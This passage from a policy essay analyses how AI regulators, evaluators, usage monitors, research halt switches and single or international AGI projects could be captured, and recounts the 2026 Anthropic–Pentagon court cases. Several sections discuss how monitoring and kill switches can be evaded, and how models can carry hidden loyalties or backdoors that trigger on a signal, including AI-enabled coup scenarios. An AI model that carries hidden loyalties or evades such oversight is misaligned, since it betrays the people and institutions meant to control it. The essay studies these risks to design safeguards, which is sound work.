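Rasser argues that the current informal system is already captured. A competitor's private report set off the June shutdown, officials judged it in secret, and the government published no independent check of it. He says the risk of capture is "strictly less" in a statutory agency than in a system that depends on which chief executive has a Cabinet secretary's phone number.

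He is right that the informal system is easy to abuse, but that doesn't prove anyone captured it. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor, and nobody has shown that Amazon's chief executive wanted to hurt Anthropic or that officials acted in bad faith.

"Strictly less" is also too strong, because a captor could do more with the agency than with the informal system. The June order was clumsy and unpopular, and lasted 18 days. Rasser's agency could delay every frontier model for a month, or choose remedies that few outsiders would notice, such as narrower access. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that officials misuse the informal system and do 50 units of harm, for an expected harm of 10 units. If the agency cuts the chance to 5%, it reduces expected harm only if a misuse does less than 200 units of harm. As with the AI Kill Switch Act, Congress would also have to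 stop officials from using export law instead.

### Making the regulator go to court

Two days before the June shutdown, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a government power to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. This power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

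Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out possible protections that lawmakers can combine. An agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk. These violations include a missing report, an evaluation by someone without enough independence, skill, time or access, and an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would have to ask a court to impose the remedy, except perhaps when a catastrophe was imminent. Even then, its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

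If all these rules had applied in June, the government could not have acted on Amazon's report alone. It would have needed one of the listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. That would have made it harder to punish Anthropic on a pretext, but it would also have slowed the response to a real danger that the evaluator had missed.

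The evaluators would then become a target. Officials who couldn't block a model directly could declare its evaluator unqualified, which is one of the listed violations. They could then ask a court to bar the developer from releasing new models until it found another evaluator. A captor could also decline to sue a friend whose model had failed, but that would be hard to hide because the evaluators would publish their own reviews. Anthropic also wants states to keep their power to regulate unless Congress passes a strong federal law, so a state might act if a captured federal agency did not.

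Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposal partly answers that charge by exempting small newcomers but not Anthropic. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But the agency would review these thresholds every year, and established companies could lobby to lower them just as a rival started to catch up.

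### Letting developers choose who certifies them

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies would certify developers. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, but the system wouldn't depend on a government power to block models. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly, and a threshold set for today's frontier models will soon cover smaller companies.

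Anyone who captured this system for political ends would gain little from it. They could withdraw a certifier's authorisation, which would remove its clients' legal protection, but those clients could still sell their models. The drawback of such limited power is that a reckless developer could decline to join, and no certifier could stop it.

Because developers would choose their certifier, a private body could attract clients by setting lax standards. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom".

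How well any safeguard works depends on what a developer stands to lose. Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer $30 million a year more than a lenient one, and legal protection is worth $200 million a year. The lenient certifier is the better deal unless choosing it raises the yearly chance of losing that protection by more than 15 percentage points. The government must therefore be willing to withdraw authorisation from lenient certifiers. A government friendly to industry might not do this, and a hostile one may target the certifiers of companies it dislikes.

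*Both eyes open* (2023), which studies a similar market of private regulators, warns that companies could reward regulators for approving AI systems. It adds that such a market could be worse than no regulation, because it might act as a "smokescreen" that discourages politicians from stepping in. It still argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties are more likely to avoid capture than a single public one.

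There may be too few developers to support several competing private regulators. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) points out that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. Even with six frontier developers and three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and might lose half its income by failing one of them.

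Anthropic suggests government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. Evaluators would then not gain clients by being lenient. However, random assignment would also remove much of the competition that Ball wants, and whoever controlled the ratings could exclude honest evaluators.

### Comparing the designs

The table applies the four questions to these proposals and to a basic licence from a single agency.

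| Design | Added power | Selectivity | Lost protection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency licenses each release | Can stop a new model by doing nothing | Down to one model | Agency can approve a friend's model | Slow, unless silence counts as approval |
| Voluntary review under the June 2 order | Small alone, large when officials threaten export controls | High, because the threshold is secret | Officials can decide that a friend's model is not covered | The order gives developers no rights in court |
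| Rasser's agency | Can delay releases and issue temporary orders | High, with a choice of remedies | Leaders can ignore a danger, though findings are public | Orders lapse, and courts can review them |
| Anthropic's court route | Small without a listed violation and a judge | Lower, if courts enforce equal treatment | Agency can decline to sue | Fast court review |
| Ball's private certifiers | Can remove legal protection | One certifier's clients | Reckless developers can stay out | Developers can move to another certifier |

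The last two designs best resist political capture, but they rely heavily on private evaluators, whom the companies may find easier to influence than a public agency. Someone who mainly fears a hostile president might accept that risk, but anyone who thinks a reckless company could cause a catastrophe would probably prefer Rasser's agency, because it can act before a court does.

### Why open-weight models limit every licensor

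A regulator can revoke a licence for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but revocation does little once the weights are public. An honest regulator's only good chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model is therefore before its release. Restricting who receives the weights may not keep them private. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power.

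Foreign models further limit what the regulator can control. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June order and advertised it as available regardless of borders. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical of AI users, but an American licensing agency has little control over the models many of them now choose.

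Open models also make it harder for a tyrant to use licences against critics. A newspaper that loses access to an American model can download an open one and run it on its own computers. If open models are six months behind the best closed ones, the tyrant can deny critics only the last six months of progress, but an honest regulator can also keep a dangerous ability from the public for only about six months.

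As with shutdown orders, the honest regulator probably loses more than the captor, because attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. A captor who wants to influence what AI models tell millions of people can still put pressure on the companies that sell them, because those companies need licences for their own models and can't avoid it by downloading someone else's.

A captor could also try to block the alternatives by refusing to license any open-weight model and forbidding American data centres to run foreign ones. Copies on private computers would survive, but the largest models need more hardware than most people own. An honest regulator might adopt the same rules to stop people using AI to make biological weapons, so the rules alone wouldn't prove bad intent. Congress could make these rules harder to abuse by requiring published evidence of a specific danger before the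 regulator refuses an open release, and by protecting people who use models already public.

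## Central oversight of models and of the companies that build them

Central oversight is continuous, whereas a licensing agency examines a model when its developer asks for permission. What a captor gains depends on the form of oversight. If one body inspects all the leading models, the captor learns where each is weak. If one system monitors how people use the models, the captor can watch the users. If one project builds the models, the captor may have the strongest AI in the world, with nobody else able to match it. In 2026, AI companies and the US government put parts of the first two forms into practice.

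### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of a final model also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound because the breach involved an unreleased model.

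In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, but Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

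The company decides which evaluators to let in, and they can't stop it from deploying a model. The public sees only what the evaluators publish. If a company's leaders wanted to hide something, the first outward sign might be a heavily redacted report or no report. Evaluators could make both easier to notice by announcing when each report is due and, when they publish it, stating how many passages the company removed and why.

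Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also raises the question of how to make the results useful. A friendly company could let evaluators see everything and then ignore their findings, so evaluators also need someone outside the company who will act on what they find.

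### Why reading a model is safer than changing it

Suppose a captor takes over an inspection agency and learns that a certain phrasing gets a model to help with hacking. The captor can use the trick or sell it. But each use goes through the developer's servers, where staff may notice it, and the trick stops working once they fix the flaw. Another inspector may also find the flaw and report it.

A captor able to retrain the model could make it give slightly worse legal advice to the opposition party, and millions of other users would notice nothing. If engineers then used that model to help build the next one, the fault might carry over. To fix it, someone would have to suspect the fault, find it, and have the authority to change the model back.

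A captor can redirect a model without retraining it. If the captor controlled the computers and had a version of the model without safeguards, they could move a million copies from hospital work to searching for compromising material on judges.

Letting evaluators read a model's weights is safer than letting them change the weights only if they can't copy them, because anyone with a copy can alter it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the evaluators' connection to the outside world carries at most a gigabyte a day, copying the model out would take 1,000 days. With such a limit, evaluators who work on the company's premises can examine a model closely without being able to take a copy away. They should also have no permission to change its training code, even if an ordinary employee would.

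### Monitoring what people ask

OpenAI automatically checks some of the work that customers do through its API. The system, described in OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring*, reviews a model's reasoning and actions for problems such as destructive changes or access to sensitive data, and it can stop a conversation. It is meant to catch misbehaving models, and OpenAI says that a flag does not establish that the user broke a rule. But the system could still flag or stop a newspaper's use of a model to search leaked documents, because that work routinely involves sensitive data.

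OpenAI controls these checks. A customer can tell when a conversation stops, but a captor who only wanted to read the conversation would let it continue.

Central oversight might send every company's flags to one agency. Suppose people have a billion conversations with AI models each day and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 900 correct flags and about a million false ones. Officials would have to choose which to read first. An honest agency would start with the flags about nerve agents, but a captured one could start with the flags about journalists, and its choice would look just as routine.

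Reading a million flags at a minute each would take about 2,100 people a full working day. Such staff shortages have long protected people from their governments. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let governments watch more of the population and enforce laws selectively against opponents.

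An agency could get most of the safety benefit from less information. Companies could keep the conversations, tell the agency only how many flags of each type they had, and identify a user only with a judge's approval. Someone who captured the agency would then learn that 40 people had asked about nerve agents, but not who had searched the leaked documents. But an honest agency would also find it harder to spot an attacker who spread a plan across several companies' models.

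### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has also centralised its power to stop its own research. *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including those used for training and evaluation. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if Control Room goes down.

OpenAI controls the switch, so a government would have to order the company to use it. The switch is much faster than the June shutdown, which took nearly five hours. But it covers research, so using it would not cut off a newspaper's access. Its use would also be harder to see from outside than the shutdown of a public service, which millions of people would notice. When a research job stops, only the staff who were using it may know.

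A captor inside the company might want to stop an evaluation that was about to expose a hidden fault in a model, or to leave a dangerous experiment running. An intruder who could break Control Room could halt the company's research, because the default that protects the public if the system fails is to stop that research.

A wrongful halt in research usually wastes some computing time, while a failure to halt could be disastrous, so it makes sense to let any one of many people stop a job but require several to approve a restart. If any of 20 engineers can order a halt, a captor who wants a dangerous job to continue has to win over or block all 20. Automatically sending outside evaluators a record of every halt and restart would make it harder for a manager to stop the evaluators' tests and blame a technical fault.

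### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*). Two weeks later, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force was focusing on using current law to get companies to behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington.

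Using current law is less modest than it sounds, because current law was enough for the June order. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the voluntary review covers. The same part of government can therefore learn what a model can do, decide whether it counts as dangerous, and advise the president on what to do to its developer. The president can dismiss Clayton and Bessent but not Vance, who is still part of the same administration.

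Unlike a formal order, a phone call from the head of intelligence leaves the public with nothing to examine, and a company that hopes for government contracts may prefer not to mention it. Religious and consumer groups can speak when they are consulted, but they also need to know what officials have asked companies to do. The task force could publish each request it makes to a company, after a fixed delay if the details are secret.

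### How a few people could use AI to seize power

The worst outcome of central control would be for someone to capture it and use it to take over the state. Forethought's report argues that AI much more capable than AI was in 2025 could let a very small group do this, even in an established democracy.

Dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can resign or leak documents. The first risk the report describes is that leaders will replace these people with AI systems that obey them personally. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. If the designers don't specify what the robots should do when an order is illegal, the robots might carry it out. A leader wouldn't need to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

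An AI system can also have a hidden loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve the army or the government but secretly works for someone else, perhaps the head of the company that built it. Researchers have trained models that conceal a goal until a certain signal appears, although Forethought described such deception in 2025 as basic and easy to discover. The danger grows when AI does most of the work of building AI, because a chief executive could then tell obedient systems to put a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and no human engineer would need to know.

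The remaining risk is that a few people have exclusive access to an AI that is superhuman at hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy. They could use it before the army had deployed any robots. Companies have good reasons to restrict such abilities, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations, but each restriction leaves fewer people with the same tools as a potential captor.

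These dangers reinforce one another, because someone with exclusive access to the best AI can use it to hide a loyalty that weaker AI can't detect. The report relies mostly on reasoning and invented scenarios, and gives no probability for a coup. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had one, because soldiers stayed loyal to democratic institutions and expected others to do the same. The report's argument is strongest where AI would remove that obstacle.

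### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought recommends rules for how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and enough independent bodies to notice when someone breaks them. Some of these safeguards work only if the person in charge is honest.

| Safeguard | Who could defeat it | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse to help with a coup | Whoever controls training, or has a version without safeguards | Other developers' models still refuse |
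| Audits for hidden loyalties | A project that limits what auditors see, or a captured auditor | A second auditor with full access |
| Dividing model development among teams that check one another's code | A chief executive who replaces the teams with obedient AI | Staff who report the change |
| Contracts that restrict government use | A government that punishes the company or changes supplier | Other suppliers that insist on the same terms |
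| Sharing strong abilities with legislators, auditors and other bodies | Whoever can withdraw their access | Anyone who can run a comparable model independently |

The report also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and keeping copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters the weights. A captor could change one copy of the fingerprint but would struggle to change all of them. The method can't detect a hidden loyalty added during training, because the fingerprint is taken from weights that already contain it.

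Forethought points out that a government can't rewrite its suppliers' terms of service on its own. But it can respond to them in other ways, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A contract term is a better safeguard if every capable supplier demands it.

Another suggestion is a remote off switch for autonomous weapons, separate from the AI that controls them. The switch would help stop weapons that took part in a coup. But anyone who captured it could disable the units defending the government, so several commanders should have to agree before it can be used on a large force.

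Even safeguards that a determined leader could remove may prevent some coups. Many leaders would never plan to seize power but might do so if they found it easy. Removing a safeguard requires time and an excuse, and it may alert other people. This argument is plausible for an ambitious executive who happens to find an opportunity, but much less plausible for a president who has already dismissed the inspectors.

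### The case for and against a single project

Some people want the United States or its allies to combine their leading developers into one project. Companies that race each other may neglect safety, and combining them would remove some of the pressure to do so. One project would also have fewer security systems for a spy to attack and could get more help from the government. If pooling chips gave it a larger lead over China, it could slow down when the work became most dangerous without falling behind.

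Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines each of these claims. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the work people do.) Teams inside one project may still race one another, while rival companies have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. China might respond by combining its own developers, and a large American project might be slow and bureaucratic. A single project would be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attempts at theft. Forethought concludes that the effects on security and the race with China are unclear.

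Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise to check its work, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would probably work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with. The designers could add checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would make a project obey them "once it has huge amounts of power". Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would be harmful overall.

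Supporters also argue that if each separate developer has some chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, more developers mean more chances. This argument resembles Bostrom's urn. The table uses invented numbers to combine this accident risk with the risk of capture. It assumes that a captor has a 10% chance of taking any one project, and that five projects can keep each other in check unless a captor takes at least three.

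| Chance that one project causes a catastrophe | Catastrophe or capture with one project | With five independent projects | With five projects that one captor can take together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 23.3% | 30.4% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 14.4% |

One project is safer if accidents are likely, while five independent projects are safer if accidents are fairly unlikely. Five companies that all obey the same president have the accident risk of five projects and the capture risk of one. The table is based on the assumptions that a catastrophe and a capture are equally bad and that one large project is no more careful than a small one, which supporters of a single project would dispute.

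The four questions also separate a single project from milder kinds of central control.

| Arrangement | Added power | Selectivity | Lost protection | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who can read but not change models | Knowledge of weaknesses | Can leak one company's secrets | Can keep quiet about a friend's model | Companies can fix flaws but not recover secrets |
| One agency that sees how people use models | Surveillance of users | Down to one person | Can ignore flags about friends | Nobody can undo the reading |
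| OpenAI's central halt | Can stop research jobs | Down to one job | Managers can let a dangerous job run | Staff can restart a job |
| Super Intelligence Force | Little new legal power, but a stronger position to apply pressure | Down to one company | Can leave a friend alone | Depends on which law officials use |
| One project that builds all the strongest models | Exclusive use of those models | Can choose almost any target | No rival can check for hidden faults | May be impossible |

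If a government insists on a single project, Forethought recommends keeping as much of it as possible in private hands and letting several organisations sell access to its models. Legislative committees, courts and preferably allied countries should oversee it, and no official should be able to make the main decisions alone. These measures would help most if Congress adopted them before the project had a model that could help someone evade them.

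### Laboratories that check one another

Several developers of similar ability could do some of the work of a central inspector. One company's AI could monitor another's when it does important jobs, and an army could buy its systems from several suppliers so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems wouldn't affect the rest. Madison's idea of setting ambition against ambition fits here, since a company gains customers by finding a rival's faults.

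If an audit by one rival has a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, four independent audits have about a 94% chance of finding it. But if all four companies use the same auditing software, and the software can't recognise that kind of loyalty, all four audits will miss it.

Rivals may also exaggerate the flaws they find. In June, Amazon, which is both a rival of Anthropic and an investor in it, reported a flaw in Anthropic's model that looked less serious after further tests. Except in an emergency, a second laboratory should reproduce a finding before anyone acts on it. A company also won't want a competitor to read its most valuable secrets, so a nonprofit such as METR may be a more acceptable inspector. However, if one nonprofit inspected every company, a spy there could learn all their secrets.

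One actor may be able to capture several separate companies at once. American developers answer to the same government, buy many of their chips from the same supplier and in some cases have the same investors. A president might use the threat of export controls to make them all stop reporting a favoured company's faults. A laboratory in another country would be harder to silence, which is one argument for international control.

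### Sharing control among countries

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out an unusually specific plan, modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The plan places half of the computing power in the United States, gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres, and divides the encrypted weights among the founders.

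The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what rules it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. Anyone who captured the US vote could therefore block any major decision, including enforcement against the United States, but would need the support of five of the eight other founders to pass one.

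Companies could buy part of the project but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors, and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise to 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The founders' rule would then be the only remaining barrier to capture, and the draft treaty attached to the plan omits it. The draft's list of major decisions also omits who may use a model before its release, so a simple majority could apparently give a few American officials exclusive access.

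The more independent the partners are, the more protection they add. If each of the other eight founders independently has a 10% chance of siding with a captor in Washington, the chance that at least five do so is about 0.04%. If they depend on American troops, chips and intelligence, and pressure from Washington has a 50% chance of working on each, the chance rises to 36%.

The kill switches have the opposite problem. If any founder can use them alone, and each of the nine has an independent 10% chance of capture, there is a 61% chance that at least one captured founder could stop the whole project. An honest country could almost always stop a dangerous training run, but one bad government could also threaten to shut down the world's leading AI unless its demands were met. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder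 can destroy only the chips it owns.

Dividing a model's weights into pieces protects the stored model from a thief who gets only a few of the pieces. It gives less protection against a government that seizes a data centre where the model is already running, because running the model requires unlocking the weights.

Forethought tentatively favours an international project, although it worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. It has grown more hesitant since drafting the plan, because it now thinks it more likely that AI's ability to improve its own software will speed up progress only modestly, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI behave as intended. Its related note, *AGI and World Government*, argues that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government, and therefore recommends that it begin as a temporary arrangement among democracies.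 Under the draft treaty, the members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Five years is longer than an American presidential term, and a captor with exclusive use of AGI might not need that long.

One actor could also capture all the partners without any political pressure. If all nine governments took advice from the project's own AI, a hidden loyalty in that system could influence every country that was supposed to hold the others accountable. Each member would be safer if it kept some human advisers, and some models that the project had not built, to check the shared system's advice.

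## Whether courts and legislatures can restrain a hostile controller

Appeal rights, judicial warrants and reports to Congress depend on someone outside the controller's office to stop misuse. They work only if that person acts before the damage is done, doesn't answer to the captor, and hears from somebody willing to complain. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is a good test, because the company had money, good lawyers and wide support, and it went to court within days.

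### How the Pentagon came to call Anthropic a risk

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the company gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself and that AI allows kinds of surveillance existing law was not written to address.

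On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

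The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4 the official who wrote the memorandum sent Amodei new contract wording and said "I think we are very close here". It would be unusual to say this to someone suspected of sabotage.

The determination rested on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. So on March 9 Anthropic sued in California over the older law, known as section 3252, and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

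### Two laws, two results

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, had denied the company a hearing beforehand, and had no authority under section 3252 to make military contractors boycott Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models already running on military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

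On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. An important difference between the laws is that Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, while the 2018 Act covers "any person". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

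The 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its operation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic trains Claude and decides what it should refuse to do, so on this reading the company manipulates Claude to deny some functions. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter.

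Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch. In California it had shown, without contradiction, that it could not see what the military asked Claude and could not change or stop a model once it was deployed. The majority replied that the Pentagon needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. A developer's ordinary influence over its next model can therefore count as a security risk even if the developer has no control over the current one.

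Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that surrounding words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the Act covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The designation was still in force in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive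 in three major cases since 2018.

The split result shows why overlapping powers help a captor. If an official has two legal routes to the same punishment, and a court has an independent 70% chance of blocking each, it has only a 49% chance of blocking both. This is one more reason for a new AI law to close off older routes such as export control.

### Each side sees the other as the captor

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic, a private company, had gained a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic is unelected and a developer with bad motives could train a model to fail at a critical moment.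 A hidden loyalty, one of the main dangers in the literature on AI-enabled coups, would reach an army in the same way, through the developer's training.

But every developer shapes its models through training, so by the majority's reasoning every developer poses some version of this risk. The Pentagon's next supplier will have the same technical power as Anthropic and will differ mainly in having signed the contract. The Secretary therefore has wide discretion over whom to designate. A developer that trains its models to refuse to help with a coup, as a safety measure, also limits what they will do for a military customer, and a hostile Secretary could call that a supply chain risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to suspend any account, which is a much more direct way to deny service than training.

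The designation covers only government supply chains, so a captor couldn't use it to silence a newspaper. But the case gives a captor a useful precedent, at least under this Act, because a court that treats motive as irrelevant has less reason to examine whether an official acted out of spite.

### How long the courts took

Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the court's docket, gives the dates in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) gives the date of the first ruling in California.

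| Decision | Date in 2026 | Days after Anthropic filed |
|---|---|---|
| California judge's first ruling for Anthropic | March 26 | 17 |
| Appeals court refuses to suspend the designation | April 8 | 30 |
| California judge's final ruling for Anthropic | August 27 | 171 |
| Appeals court upholds the other designation | September 25 | 200 |

The June shutdown lasted 18 days. Anthropic had taken ten days to file its cases after Hegseth's announcement, and the quickest ruling came 17 days later. On that schedule, a suit over the June order would have produced a first ruling on July 9, nine days after Commerce lifted the controls. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two if convinced of an emergency, but a judge with one evening to decide whether to switch a supposed cyberweapon back on will probably be cautious.

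The appeals court was cautious even though it had four weeks to consider the case. It refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during an armed conflict. It also held that any error in the Pentagon's acting without advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had a later chance to respond. The Pentagon had sent the company its supporting documents on March 19 and rejected its objections on June 3. A captor could likewise act first and hear objections later, while the target loses business.

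Two of the three appeals judges gave the Pentagon wide latitude on national security, as American courts often do. An official who can describe a misuse as a security measure therefore gets some of the benefit of a captured court even when the judges are honest.

### Why Anthropic did not sue in June

Anthropic sued within two weeks of the February announcement but did not sue over the June export order, which hurt it more directly. The company doesn't seem to have explained why. Rozenshtein observed at the time that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic could get its models back as soon as Commerce lifted the order, while a suit might have taken months and annoyed the only people who could help sooner. Export law is also exempt from the usual rules for challenging an agency, which would have made a suit harder.

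When a controller uses its power to stop a company's main product, the company has more reason to settle each day the product is offline. Mild misuses may therefore reach court more often than severe ones, so judges would see too few of the cases that matter most.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue, filing in Washington on June 23. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and the order had cut off its developers in Canada. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), Legion called the harm immediate, irreparable and existential, arguing that AI moves too fast for a company to recover the advantage it loses during a suspension. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic was not a party, and had thanked the administration for working with it to resolve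 the matter.

According to Rasser, Legion argued that no statute gave the government this power. One possible statute, on economic emergencies, has an exception for informational materials. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had relied heavily on that doctrine in February when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

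Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and news coverage has reported no ruling in the suit. Once the government withdraws an order, judges usually have nothing left to cancel, although they sometimes decide the case anyway if the dispute is short-lived and likely to recur. A captor can exploit this by withdrawing an order just before a court rules on it and keeping the legal theory for later orders.

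Legion's suit is still encouraging, since a customer may have less to fear from the government than a developer does. Congress could extend the AI Kill Switch Act's right of petition to any customer who loses service, and let courts decide a case even after the order ends.

### When the captor controls the judges

American judges were slow and deferential, but they could still rule against the president. Hungary and Poland show how a government can prevent such rulings, mostly by passing laws.

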